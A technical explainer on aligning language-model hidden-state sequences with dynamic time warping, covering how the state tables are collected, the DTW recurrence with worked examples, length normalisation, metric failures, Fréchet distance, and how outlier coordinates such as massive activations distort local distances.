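# Dynamic time warping of language model hidden-state sequences

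## Why do the hidden states of two responses need aligning?

Dynamic time warping (DTW) is an algorithm for comparing two sequences that run through similar content at different speeds. Engineers have long applied it to speech, handwriting and recorded movement. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on simulating the human side of chatbot conversations, lists these uses. Given a fast and a slow recording of the same word, DTW pairs each moment of the first with a moment of the second, never going backwards in either, and adds up the differences between the paired moments.

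A language model's response can take the place of the recording. As the model writes, it computes a list of thousands of numbers for each piece of text, and these lists, taken in order, trace a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. Two responses to the same question give two paths, which rarely have the same number of points. The difference can be large even when the same model writes both responses. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), some reasoning models may solve a problem briefly on one attempt and at great length on the next.

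### How a response becomes a table of numbers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms of a running total called the residual stream. The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. Each layer then computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below.

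Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current token's stream, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Because of attention, a token's vector can hold far more than information about that token. For example, the vector at an equals sign may carry the numbers to its left. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of a token's stream often stores information about other tokens.

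A token's hidden state at a given layer is the content of the residual stream at that point, a vector of *d* numbers. The model's design fixes *d*, which is 4,096 in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 8,192 in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For a response of *T* tokens, the hidden states at one layer, stacked in order, form a table with *T* rows and *d* columns. This table is the response's hidden-state sequence. A 100-token response from the smaller Llama gives 100 rows of 4,096 numbers.

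The literature uses "trajectory" both for this path across tokens and for a path through the layers. A model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, so one can hold the layer fixed and move from token to token, or hold the token fixed and move up through the layers. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) and *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) both use the path through the layers, the first to compare a word's literal use with its metaphorical use. Within one model, every path through the layers has the same number of points, one for the embedding and one for each layer, so two of them already match up point by point. A path across tokens is as long as the response, so two of them can differ in length. In this report, DTW of hidden states means aligning paths across tokens.

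Results about movement across tokens do not carry over to movement across layers, or the reverse. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next at a fixed layer, and from one layer to the next at a fixed token. In a small reasoning model, movement across tokens differed between right and wrong solutions over a broad range of layers, while movement across layers differed at only a few depths. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, used both kinds of movement to try to tell correct from incorrect reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, three measures of movement across tokens averaged 0.71 to 0.74, and two measures of movement across layers averaged 0.58 and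 0.67. The scores varied a good deal between models and tasks, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.71 means little.

### Getting the table, and saying how

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, collects hidden states in two passes. First the model generates its response. Then the researcher runs the prompt and response through the model as one text, without generating anything, and saves the hidden states. A prompt of *P* tokens and a response of *T* tokens yield *P* + *T* rows. Anderson kept *T* + 1 of them: the last prompt row and all the response rows. The last prompt row is a natural starting point because the model generates the first response token from that state. No state depends on later text, so the second pass reproduces the states from generation, apart from small rounding differences.

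The alternative is to save states during generation. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, did this for 11 models, saving the states of every tenth token at five layers. This slowed generation substantially and used more compute than any other part of their work. The saved states took up about 3 terabytes.

Two researchers can follow either route and still end up with tables that nobody should compare. A reply in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Mapping Hidden-State Attractors in TinyLlama*, points out that "last hidden state" may mean the state of the last prompt token, the state of the newest response token, or a state from a later pass over the full text. The reply recommends recording the following:

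- **Layer and normalisation.** Many models rescale the vector after the final layer, before turning it into word probabilities, and rescaling changes every distance. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the documentation for a widely used software library, warns that the last entry in its list of hidden states does not always equal the output it labels the last hidden state, for this reason.
- **Prompt tokens, kept or dropped.** Two responses to an identical prompt have identical states all the way through it. Keeping those rows adds a stretch of perfect agreement that has nothing to do with the responses.
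- **Decoding route and caching.** When the model reuses stored computations from earlier tokens, the library's last-hidden-state output covers only the newest token. Someone expecting a table then gets one row.
- **The exact model, chat template, sampling settings and numerical precision.**

The table covers only the reasoning in each response, because Gjølbye and colleagues cut off the final answer. The end of the reasoning was easy to find for models that mark it. For other models, they had to guess the boundary from signs such as the first block of code.

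### Three simple comparisons and where they fail

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 twice, once in 40 tokens and once in 100. Both responses take the same steps, but the long one spends nearly half its length restating the question. (The example is invented.)

| Step | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | tokens 1–6 | tokens 1–45 |
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 7–16 | 46–62 |
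| 17 × 4 = 68 | 17–26 | 63–78 |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 27–36 | 79–92 |
| Giving the answer | 37–40 | 93–100 |

The most obvious comparison, matching token 1 with token 1, token 2 with token 2 and so on, can pair hidden states from different stages of the two responses. At token 30, the short response is adding 340 and 68 while the long one is still restating the question. A large distance between those two states reflects a difference in wordiness, and the last 60 tokens of the long response have no match. Matching steps instead of tokens doesn't fix this. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) notes that "Step 2" can be setup in one solution and the main calculation in another.

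Mean pooling avoids matching by averaging all the rows into a single vector. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, prompted a model to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions and took the hidden states of the 128 tokens it wrote for each. They then checked whether captions with similar states belonged to images that a vision model also treats as similar. The average over all response tokens did better than the state of any single token. Averaging prompt tokens brought no improvement, and prompt states scored 0.184, compared with 0.410 for response states. These results make averaging a serious rival to more elaborate methods for representing what a response is about.

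But an average ignores the order of the hidden states, so it can't show where two responses diverge. It also depends on how long each step lasts. Restating the question makes up 15% of the short response above and 45% of the long one, so the two averages would differ even if the hidden states within each step were identical. *RDP LoRA* (2026) also raises the concern that stop words and punctuation dilute the average.

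Vilas and colleagues compromised by averaging within blocks of 500 tokens, which keeps the broad order of a long trace and smooths out the jitter but loses fine detail. Furuya and Tanimura warn that heavy smoothing can hide brief events such as backtracking. Both responses to 17 × 24 would easily fit inside one block.

Linear stretching keeps the order and brings both responses to the same length. In the example, it multiplies each position in the short response by 2.5. This pairs token 10 of the short response, in the middle of the first product, with token 25 of the long response, which is part of its restatement of the question. Token 20, in the second product, is paired with token 50, in the first. Token 30, in the addition, is paired with token 75, in the second product. Because of its long preamble, the long response is one step behind the short one throughout the middle of the calculation.

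He and colleagues applied a version of this to hidden states, using one vector per reasoning step instead of one per token. Each vector is the average of the hidden states at the four tokens before the next step begins. They assigned step *j* of an *L*-step solution to slot 1 + (*j* − 1)(*K* − 1)/(*L* − 1), rounded to a whole number, where *K* is the most common number of steps in the training data. With *K* = 5, a three-step solution fills slots 1, 3 and 5.

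Some of He and colleagues' results favour matching steps by relative rather than absolute position. They trained scorers to predict from the hidden state of a single step whether a solution would reach the right answer, then tested how well each scorer ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same question. A scorer that used the step nearest 80% of the way through beat one that used the third step in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, averaging 0.64 against 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. But the 80% mark often falls later than the third step, and they also found that late states separate right from wrong more easily, so the gain is not all due to better matching. They also report that hidden states form clearer groups by relative phase than by step number (0.53 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they measured the higher figure within single questions and the lower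 one across different questions, so better matching does not explain all of that difference either.

*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives better support for linear stretching. Its linear classifiers could predict from a single hidden state roughly which tenth of the reasoning trace it came from, so states at the same fraction of two traces have something in common. The signal was weaker on longer traces, though, and two responses that are both halfway through may be on different steps.

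Each path could instead be reduced to a single number, without matching states, but length affects those numbers too. Gjølbye and colleagues divided the straight-line distance between a path's first and last states by the distance travelled along it. Longer paths score lower on this ratio almost automatically. Harder problems draw longer responses, so they seemed to produce less direct paths. Once the researchers removed the part of the score that length predicted, the relation reversed in programming, mathematics and logic problems.

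### What warping assumes

DTW does not require a fixed rate of progress. In the example, it can pair the short response's 6 tokens of restatement with the long one's 45, then 10 tokens with 17, and so on to the end. Among all such pairings, it finds the one with the smallest total difference. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) compared machine-written text with human writing in three ways, and only DTW explicitly matched positions. Its sequences held one number per position, measured on the text, so the study is a precedent for the method but not evidence about hidden states.

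This freedom rests on the assumption that both responses pass through corresponding states in the same order, though at different speeds. The assumption fails if one response takes its steps in a different order or has steps the other lacks. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that real responses meet this assumption. In their experiment, the model's states went through a regular series of phases: a generic preamble, a repetition of the prompt, a stretch of recall and a description of the scene. The phases were much the same across runs, though the wording varied. However, this pattern appeared in averages over 1,024 responses to one kind of prompt, and individual responses could skip a phase even if the average looks orderly. The phases also disappeared when the researchers ran one model's text through a different model, so anyone aligning two responses should note which model wrote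 each text as well as which model supplied the hidden states.

Even when the steps come in the same order, the hidden states that DTW matches differ because the text before them differs. *ControlJEPA* (2026) writes the hidden state at token *t* as a function of the text up to and including *t*. When DTW pairs token 30 of the short response with token 85 of the long one, both states belong to the addition of 340 and 68. But the first reflects the prompt and 30 tokens of response, while the second reflects the prompt and 85 tokens, more than half of them restatement. The distance between the two vectors therefore depends on the earlier text as well as the current step.

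Even when the distance between their hidden states is zero at one token and one layer, two responses can continue differently because, as Anderson notes, attention draws on all the previous tokens. *ControlJEPA* simplifies this by treating the next state as depending only on the current state and the next token. The two responses could match closely at the addition even if the long one had made and corrected a multiplication mistake that the short one never made.

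## How does dynamic time warping find the matching?

DTW comes from speech recognition. MARUM's *Background to Pattern Matching and Alignment via DTW* lists a 1968 article by the Soviet researcher T. K. Vintsyuk among the first publications on the technique. Few people outside the Soviet Union knew of it until the 1980s, and engineers in Japan developed the same idea independently. Their best-known account is Sakoe and Chiba's *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition* (1978).

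Sakoe and Chiba turned each recording into a sequence of vectors, one every 18 milliseconds. Each vector had ten numbers, one for each band of sound frequencies. To identify a word, their program compared it with stored recordings and picked the closest. One test used 50 Japanese place names, including easily confused pairs such as Chiba and Shiga. The program got 5.9% of 1,000 recordings wrong with linear stretching and 1.5% wrong with a warping method that the two had presented in 1973.

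### Three rules for a path

Call the two sequences X, with *N* elements, and Y, with *M*. The cost matrix C is a table of local distances: C(*i*, *j*) says how different the *i*-th element of X is from the *j*-th element of Y. A warping path is a list of cells in this table, and each cell on it matches one element of X with one of Y. Müller (2007), in the textbook chapter *Dynamic Time Warping*, gives three conditions that every path must meet:

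1. It starts at (1, 1) and ends at (*N*, *M*).
2. It never goes back in either sequence.
3. It never jumps. Each step moves forward by one element in X, in Y or in both.

The third condition implies the second, but Müller keeps the second for clarity. Together, the conditions give every token at least one partner. If one response contains a digression that the other lacks, the path still has to match the digression to part of the other response, and the mismatch adds to the total.

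The first condition requires the opening tokens to be matched to each other, however different they are. When the prompts are identical, keeping the last prompt row at the start of each sequence, as Anderson did, means that this required match pairs two identical rows and adds no distance.

The DTW distance is the smallest sum of local distances along any path. Checking every path is impractical for all but very short sequences. There are 25 possible paths for a sequence of three elements and one of four, and 1,462,563 for two sequences of ten.

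### The recurrence

DTW avoids the full search through dynamic programming, which means solving small versions of a problem first and reusing the answers. Let D(*i*, *j*) be the lowest cost of aligning the first *i* elements of X with the first *j* elements of Y. Then

D(*i*, *j*) = C(*i*, *j*) + *m*

where *m* is the smallest of three values already in the table: D(*i*−1, *j*) in the cell above, D(*i*, *j*−1) in the cell to the left, and D(*i*−1, *j*−1) in the cell diagonally up and to the left.

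A path can enter a cell only from above, from the left or diagonally. If the path has the lowest possible total, the part before that step must also have the lowest total of any route to the neighbouring cell, because otherwise a better route could replace it. So only three stored values of D are needed to compute the value for each new cell. Cells in the top row and the left column can be reached from only one direction, so D there is a running total of C.

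Take X = (1, 3, 4) and Y = (1, 2, 4, 4), with the absolute difference as the local distance. The cost matrix C is:

| | y₁ = 1 | y₂ = 2 | y₃ = 4 | y₄ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | **0** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ = 3 | 2 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 4 | 3 | 2 | **0** | **0** |

Applying the recurrence row by row gives the accumulated costs D:

| | y₁ = 1 | y₂ = 2 | y₃ = 4 | y₄ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
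| x₁ = 1 | **0** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| x₂ = 3 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| x₃ = 4 | 5 | 3 | **1** | **1** |

For D(2, 2), the neighbours are 1 (above), 2 (left) and 0 (diagonal). The smallest is 0, and adding C(2, 2) = 1 gives 1. For D(3, 3), the neighbours are 2, 3 and 1. The smallest is 1, and adding C(3, 3) = 0 gives 1. The bottom right corner holds the DTW cost of the whole alignment, which is 1.

Backtracking recovers the matching by starting in the corner, (3, 4), and stepping each time to the neighbour that supplied the minimum. The neighbours of (3, 4) hold 3 above, 1 to the left and 2 on the diagonal, so the first step goes left to (3, 3). The next two steps are diagonal, to (2, 2) and then (1, 1). Read forwards, the path is (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (3, 4), shown in bold in both tables. It matches the 3 in X with the 2 in Y, and the single 4 in X with both 4s in Y. No path could have a smaller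 total distance, because the 3 is at least 1 away from everything in Y.

This example has a single path with the smallest total distance, but others have several. Müller describes a pair of sequences, with four and three elements, that has three paths tied for the smallest total, and breaks ties with a fixed rule. Exact ties should be rare with hidden states, because the distances between them are long decimals. Near-ties are a more realistic concern. A rounding difference can then change the matching while barely changing the total distance, so the total distance is more reliable than the matching.

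### The same procedure with hidden states

For hidden states, only the way C is filled changes. Each entry is one number, the local distance between row *i* of the first hidden-state sequence and row *j* of the second. The 40-token and 100-token responses to 17 × 24 give a cost matrix with 4,000 entries. The recurrence and backtracking then run on this matrix as above, without using the vectors again.

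Sakoe and Chiba already worked with vectors, so applying dynamic time warping (DTW) to vectors such as hidden states does not extend the original method. *Frequently asked questions*, a help page for the dtw software package, has an entry for readers who believe they have invented multidimensional DTW. According to the same page, users can also compute the table of local distances themselves and give it to the program instead of the sequences, which is useful for applying an unusual distance between hidden states.

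*SALA* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rules and recurrence to choose worked examples for a prompt. A language model breaks each question into a series of reasoning operations, such as arithmetic or selecting a set, and a text-embedding model turns the description of each operation into a vector. DTW then compares the series for a new question with the series for each candidate example. Because each series consists of a few embeddings of short descriptions, the results are not direct evidence about hidden states.

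### Why longer responses cost more

A path has at least max(*N*, *M*) pairs, because every token must be matched, and at most *N* + *M* − 1, when it has no diagonal steps. For the two responses to 17 × 24, that is between 100 and 139 pairs. Each pair adds its local distance to the total. If every local distance were 0.2, the DTW cost would be 20, from a path of 100 pairs. Two responses ten times as long would have a cost of 200, even though they match equally well.

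In *Acoustic Absement in Detail*, Kelley (2023) matched recordings of 1,000 English words to stored templates. Short words had lower costs on average, so choosing the lowest raw cost biased the results towards them. Dividing by length would have turned the total into an average, but Kelley wanted duration to keep some influence. After trying several formulas, Kelley chose to divide by the square root of the template's length. With this formula, the program recognised 57.9% of the words.

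Dividing by the number of pairs on the path, as Ji and colleagues do, gives the average local distance between matched elements. This average is easy to interpret, but the division happens after DTW has chosen the path, so it doesn't affect the choice. Take X = (0, 4) and Y = (3, 1). The diagonal path has a total distance of 3 + 3 = 6, an average of 3. The path through (1, 2) has a total of 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, an average of about 2.33. DTW picks the diagonal path because its total is lower, and the resulting average is 3. The same recurrence can't search for the lowest average because the divisor would depend on the path, as *Frequently asked questions* explains.

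The average also depends on how much warping took place. When a path matches a long run of tokens in one response to a single token in the other, it includes a pair for each token in the run. If the distances in those pairs are small, they reduce the effect of a real disagreement elsewhere on the average.

The other common divisor, *N* + *M*, is the same for every path, but it doesn't give a true average with the plain recurrence. Suppose all local distances equal *δ*. The path with the smallest total distance then has max(*N*, *M*) pairs, and its normalised distance is *δ* × max(*N*, *M*) / (*N* + *M*). This is 0.5*δ* for two responses of equal length, 0.71*δ* for 40 tokens against 100, and close to *δ* when one response is far longer. Responses of unequal length therefore look worse matched than responses of equal length with the same local distances. The R Project's manual for the dtw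 package classes the plain recurrence as one that cannot be normalised.

Sakoe and Chiba's solution was to count the local distance twice on a diagonal step:

D(*i*, *j*) = min( D(*i*−1, *j*) + C(*i*, *j*), D(*i*, *j*−1) + C(*i*, *j*), D(*i*−1, *j*−1) + 2C(*i*, *j*) )

They also count the first cell twice. A diagonal step uses one element from each sequence and now has a weight of 2, while a sideways or downward step uses one element and has a weight of 1. The weights on any path add up to *N* + *M*, so dividing the weighted sum of distances by *N* + *M* gives a weighted average, and the path that minimises the sum also minimises the average. If all local distances are *δ*, the average is *δ* whatever the lengths of the sequences.

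Doubling can change the matching as well as the score. The plain recurrence favours diagonal steps, since one diagonal step adds one local distance, while a step right and a step down add two. In the worked example, the doubled version gives a total distance of 2, or 2/7 ≈ 0.29 after division, and two paths now tie for that total. The second matches the 1 in X to the 2 in Y before moving down to (2, 2).

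After this change, backtracking by stepping to the neighbour with the smallest accumulated cost can return the wrong path, because it ignores the extra cost of the diagonal step. *Frequently asked questions* gives a four-by-four example in which this shortcut returns a path with a cost of 77 when the minimum is 72. Recording which step gave the minimum for each cell while filling in D avoids the error.

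Doubling the diagonal weight makes the arithmetic sounder but does not guarantee better results. In *Dynamic Programming Variations in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Moore compared both weightings on words and vowels spoken by one phonetician. When the total distance was divided by the summed lengths, doubling the diagonal weight raised accuracy slightly on digits, from 91.8% to 92.3%, but lowered it on vowels from 93.0% to 84.0%. The single-speaker sets are small, but these results are a reason to try both weightings on hidden states.

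Sequence length still affects even the doubled version. If we cut two long, unrelated sequences in half, align the first halves with each other and the second halves with each other, and join the two paths, we get a valid path for the full sequences. The full cost is therefore never more than the sum of the two parts, and it is often less because the best path need not pass through both midpoints. As a result, unrelated long responses tend to look slightly more alike, per token, than unrelated short ones, so a fair baseline for a normalised cost comes from unrelated responses of similar length.

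### Why the DTW cost is not a true distance

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly from *a* to *c* is never longer than going through *b*. A distance that obeys this and a few simpler rules is a metric. DTW costs can break the triangle inequality even for very short sequences. For example, let *a* = (0), *b* = (0, 1) and *c* = (1, 1, 1), again with absolute differences.

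| Pair | Plain DTW cost | Divided by path length | Divided by *N* + *M* | Diagonal doubled, divided by *N* + *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| *b* and *c* | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| *a* and *c* | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

In every column, the bottom figure is larger than the sum of the other two, so normalising does not help. The cause is the single 1 in *b*, which adds 1 to the total when *b* is matched with *a* but can match all three 1s in *c* without adding anything. When *a* is matched directly with *c*, each of the three 1s adds to the total.

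Two different sequences can also have a DTW distance of zero. The sequences (1) and (1, 1, 1) do, but their distances from *a* are 1 and 3. Jain (2018), in *Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance*, calls this a failure of warping invariance, because slowing a sequence down can change its distance from others even though the matching was supposed to make speed irrelevant. For language models, this means a disagreement counts for more when it spans more tokens of a response. Jain built a variant without this flaw, and a classifier that labels each sequence by its nearest neighbour did about as well with it as with ordinary DTW.

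Violations of the triangle inequality can grow with sequence length. Lemire (2008), in *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound*, shows this with three sequences of equal length. For example, with 1,001 elements each, the first could be all zeros, the second all zeros except for a 0.01 in the middle, and the third all 0.01s except for a zero at each end. The dynamic time warping distance is 0.01 between the first and second, 0 between the second and third, and 9.99 between the first and third. Lemire also proves that, for sequences of equal length, a warping window bounds the violation by limiting how far apart the positions of matched elements can be.

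How often this happens depends on the data. Lemire cites a study that found no violations in about 15 million triples of voice recordings. Lemire also tested 100,000 triples for each of three kinds of artificial sequence. Random noise and a standard set of simple shapes produced no violations, but with random walks, where each value is the previous one plus a random step, 20% of triples broke the inequality. The rate for hidden states could fall anywhere in that range, and violations among the triples in a dataset are easy to count once all the pairwise costs are available.

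The failure matters most when searching a large collection, because many search indexes use the triangle inequality to skip comparisons. Suppose the query is *c*, its cost from *a* is known to be 3, and the cost between *a* and *b* is known to be 1. The triangle inequality would put *b* at least 2 from the query, so a search for anything closer than 2 would skip it. But *b* is actually 1 from the query, so the search would miss a correct result. Lemire instead computes a quick lower bound on the DTW cost and discards a candidate only when that bound is already too high.

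Clustering methods that need only a table of pairwise dissimilarities, such as those that repeatedly merge the closest groups, still work with DTW costs, and *Frequently asked questions* recommends them. However, two responses in a seemingly tight cluster may have little in common. With a metric, any two members within 1 of the cluster's centre are within 2 of each other, but here *a* and *c* are both within 1 of *b* and have a cost of 3 between them. Algorithms that use the triangle inequality to save time, as some fast versions of standard clustering methods do, can also return wrong groups.

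### Taking the largest gap instead of the sum

The discrete Fréchet distance uses the same paths but scores each one by its largest local distance. Eiter and Mannila (1994), in *Computing Discrete Fréchet Distance*, explain the underlying idea with a man walking a dog. Each follows his own route at any speed without turning back, and the distance is the shortest leash that lets both finish. The recurrence needs one change, a maximum in place of the addition:

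F(*i*, *j*) = max( C(*i*, *j*), min( F(*i*−1, *j*), F(*i*, *j*−1), F(*i*−1, *j*−1) ) )

Eiter and Mannila note that this distance obeys the triangle inequality, but that replacing the maximum with a sum, which gives DTW, loses this property. For *a*, *b* and *c* above, all three distances are 1. The distance does not need to be normalised for length, because an extra pair changes it only if that pair's gap is larger than all the others. Two different sequences can still have a distance of zero, since repeating an element adds no gap.

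A single bad match, perhaps caused by a stray piece of formatting, could determine the Fréchet distance between two responses. If two 100-token responses have identical hidden states except at one token, where the local distance is 5, their Fréchet distance and DTW cost are both 5. For two other 100-token responses whose matched states are 5 apart throughout, the Fréchet distance is still 5, but the DTW cost is 500.

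The largest gap also gives less information about which tokens belong together. In the worked example, the Fréchet distance between (1, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 4, 4) is 1, and 11 of the 25 possible paths achieve it, whereas only one path achieves the DTW cost of 1. Every path must include a gap of at least 1, and matching the other pairs more closely doesn't reduce the Fréchet distance. The Fréchet distance is therefore suited to checking whether two responses ever move far apart, while DTW is better for finding the matching itself.

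## How should two hidden states with thousands of coordinates be compared?

The local distance determines which tokens count as close when DTW aligns two sequences. Two vectors of 4,096 numbers can differ in many ways, and every distance measures some of those differences and ignores others.

### The main candidates

Let *u* and *v* be two hidden states, with *k*-th coordinates *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ. The length of *u*, written ‖*u*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and *u*·*v* is the sum of the products *u*ₖ*v*ₖ.

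| Distance | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √Σ(*u*ₖ − *v*ₖ)² | Nothing outright, but coordinates with small values barely count |
| Cosine | 1 − *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖) | The lengths of the two vectors |
| Standardised | √Σ((*u*ₖ − *v*ₖ)/σₖ)² | The usual scale of each coordinate, and correlations between coordinates |
| Mahalanobis | √((*u* − *v*)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*u* − *v*)) | The usual scale of every direction |
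| Projected | ‖*W*(*u* − *v*)‖ | Everything outside the chosen directions |

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of coordinate *k* over a large sample of tokens, and *S* is the covariance matrix, which also records how coordinates vary together. If ten coordinates always rise and fall together, the standardised distance counts the same change ten times. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. It equals the Euclidean distance after whitening, a transformation that gives every direction a variance of 1.

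Whitening requires a lot of data. For 4,096 coordinates, *S* has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The two responses to 17 × 24 supply only 140 rows, so an *S* estimated from them can't be inverted. It has to be estimated from a large reference sample instead, usually with a small constant added to its diagonal. Even then, whitening magnifies directions in which hidden states hardly vary, and some of that variation is noise.

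The rows of *W* are the directions to keep. They can be principal components, which are the directions along which a sample of hidden states varies most, or the directions used by probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property off a hidden state. With only the direction from a probe that detects addition, the distance would measure how the two states differ on that property alone.

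Whitening treats a change of one standard deviation as equally important in every direction. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) weights directions the opposite way. Steering edits hidden states to change a model's behaviour, and the paper's measure of side effects gives the most weight to changes in directions where activations are usually large. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy fell as measured side effects rose on all six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Steering has a different purpose from matching, but this result is a reason not to assume that directions with large activations are a nuisance.

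When all the vectors have the same length *r*, cosine and Euclidean distance rank pairs identically, because ‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2*r*²(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine similarity. DTW can still choose different paths under the two, because it adds distances up. Cosine distance is proportional to squared Euclidean distance here, so it gives the same path as squared Euclidean distance, but not always the same path as plain Euclidean distance. For example, if one path passes through a single cell at distance 3 and another through two cells at distance 2, the first has the smaller total with plain distances (3 against 4) but the larger total with squared ones (9 against 8). The discrete Fréchet distance leads to the same paths under all three, because it depends only on which gap is largest.

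### A few coordinates can outweigh thousands

A large coordinate distorts cosine similarity when all tokens share its value, and Euclidean distance when its value varies between tokens. Suppose *u* = (100, 1, 0) and *v* = (100, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, but without the first coordinate it is 0. Their Euclidean distance is √2 in both cases, because subtraction cancels the shared 100. If the first coordinate of *v* were 103, it would account for 9 of the squared distance of 11.

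*Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a type of language model that, unlike a transformer, compresses everything it has read into a running state of fixed size. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averages of the same model's per-token outputs had a similarity of 0.453, so the lack of separation between sentences was a problem with the running state, not the model as a whole.

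The standard reference on how individual coordinates affect cosine similarity in transformers is *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021). It split the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text into the contributions of the 768 coordinates. In the final layer of GPT-2, random tokens had an average similarity of 0.885, and three coordinates contributed 97% of it. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. The paper calls these dominant coordinates "rogue dimensions".

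A high average similarity would be harmless if the rogue coordinates added the same amount to every pair. To check, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and measured how much of the variation in the original distances the remaining coordinates could explain. In the eighth layer of BERT, with one coordinate removed, the answer was 40% for cosine similarity and 97% for Euclidean distance. In the eighth layer of GPT-2, with three removed, it was 80% for cosine and under 1% for Euclidean. Neither measure is safer across models. (Their appendix prints identical figures for RoBERTa and XLNet under both measures, which looks like a copying error, so only GPT-2 and BERT allow a comparison.)

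These models are old and small, but Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme version in larger ones in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry in a hidden state can exceed 2,600 when the median size is 0.2. These large entries appear in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they appear only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B and several other models they also appear at further punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of", mostly early in the text.

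Massive activations can have a large effect on a cost matrix. If two hidden states differ by about 0.5 in each of 4,096 coordinates, their Euclidean distance is about 32. If one of them also has a massive activation of 2,500 and the other does not, the distance is about 2,500, or 78 times as large. The optimal path will therefore strongly favor matching affected tokens with each other, regardless of the surrounding text. The positions of the affected tokens depend on the model. In LLaMA2-7B, if the prompt contains a full stop, both affected tokens are in the prompt and the response rows are unaffected.

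Sun and colleagues also found that setting four of these entries to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values left accuracy unchanged. The model depends on them as constants, and they carry almost no information about the text. A researcher can therefore delete those coordinates from the saved table without losing content. Other large coordinates would remain, because LLaMA2-7B also has ten "outlier features", coordinates that are fairly large at many tokens. None of the ten holds massive activations.

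Later work shows that the problem varies widely between models. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the onset of massive activations to a single input channel of one feed-forward part, at a position fixed for each model. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, collected hidden states at individual words and found maximum values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), some values in Gemma-3 exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and become infinite. Saving hidden states in that format would ruin the cost matrix, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

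Standardising is the simplest general remedy. If one token in a thousand has a value of 2,500 in some coordinate and the rest are near zero, that coordinate's standard deviation σₖ is about 79. After division by σₖ, a mismatch in that coordinate adds about 1,000 to the squared distance, while the squared distance between two random tokens is about 8,192 across all 4,096 coordinates. The coordinate still counts for more than its share, but it no longer determines the match. Coordinates that hardly vary need a minimum value for σₖ, or the division will magnify their rounding errors.

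Timkey and van Schijndel compared similarities between word vectors with human ratings of how alike the words are. Standardising improved agreement in nearly every layer of every model. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates vary too much. Replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector helped everywhere, though often less than standardising. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tested 19 models that turn whole texts into vectors and found that rank-based measures and sums of absolute differences beat cosine similarity where a few coordinates dominated. Removing those coordinates confirmed that they caused the gap.

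Projecting hidden states onto principal components works poorly unless the states are standardised first. Li and Subramani found that very few components accounted for 90% or more of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, and that this coincided with unusually large outliers. The leading components of raw states may therefore capture little besides the outliers.

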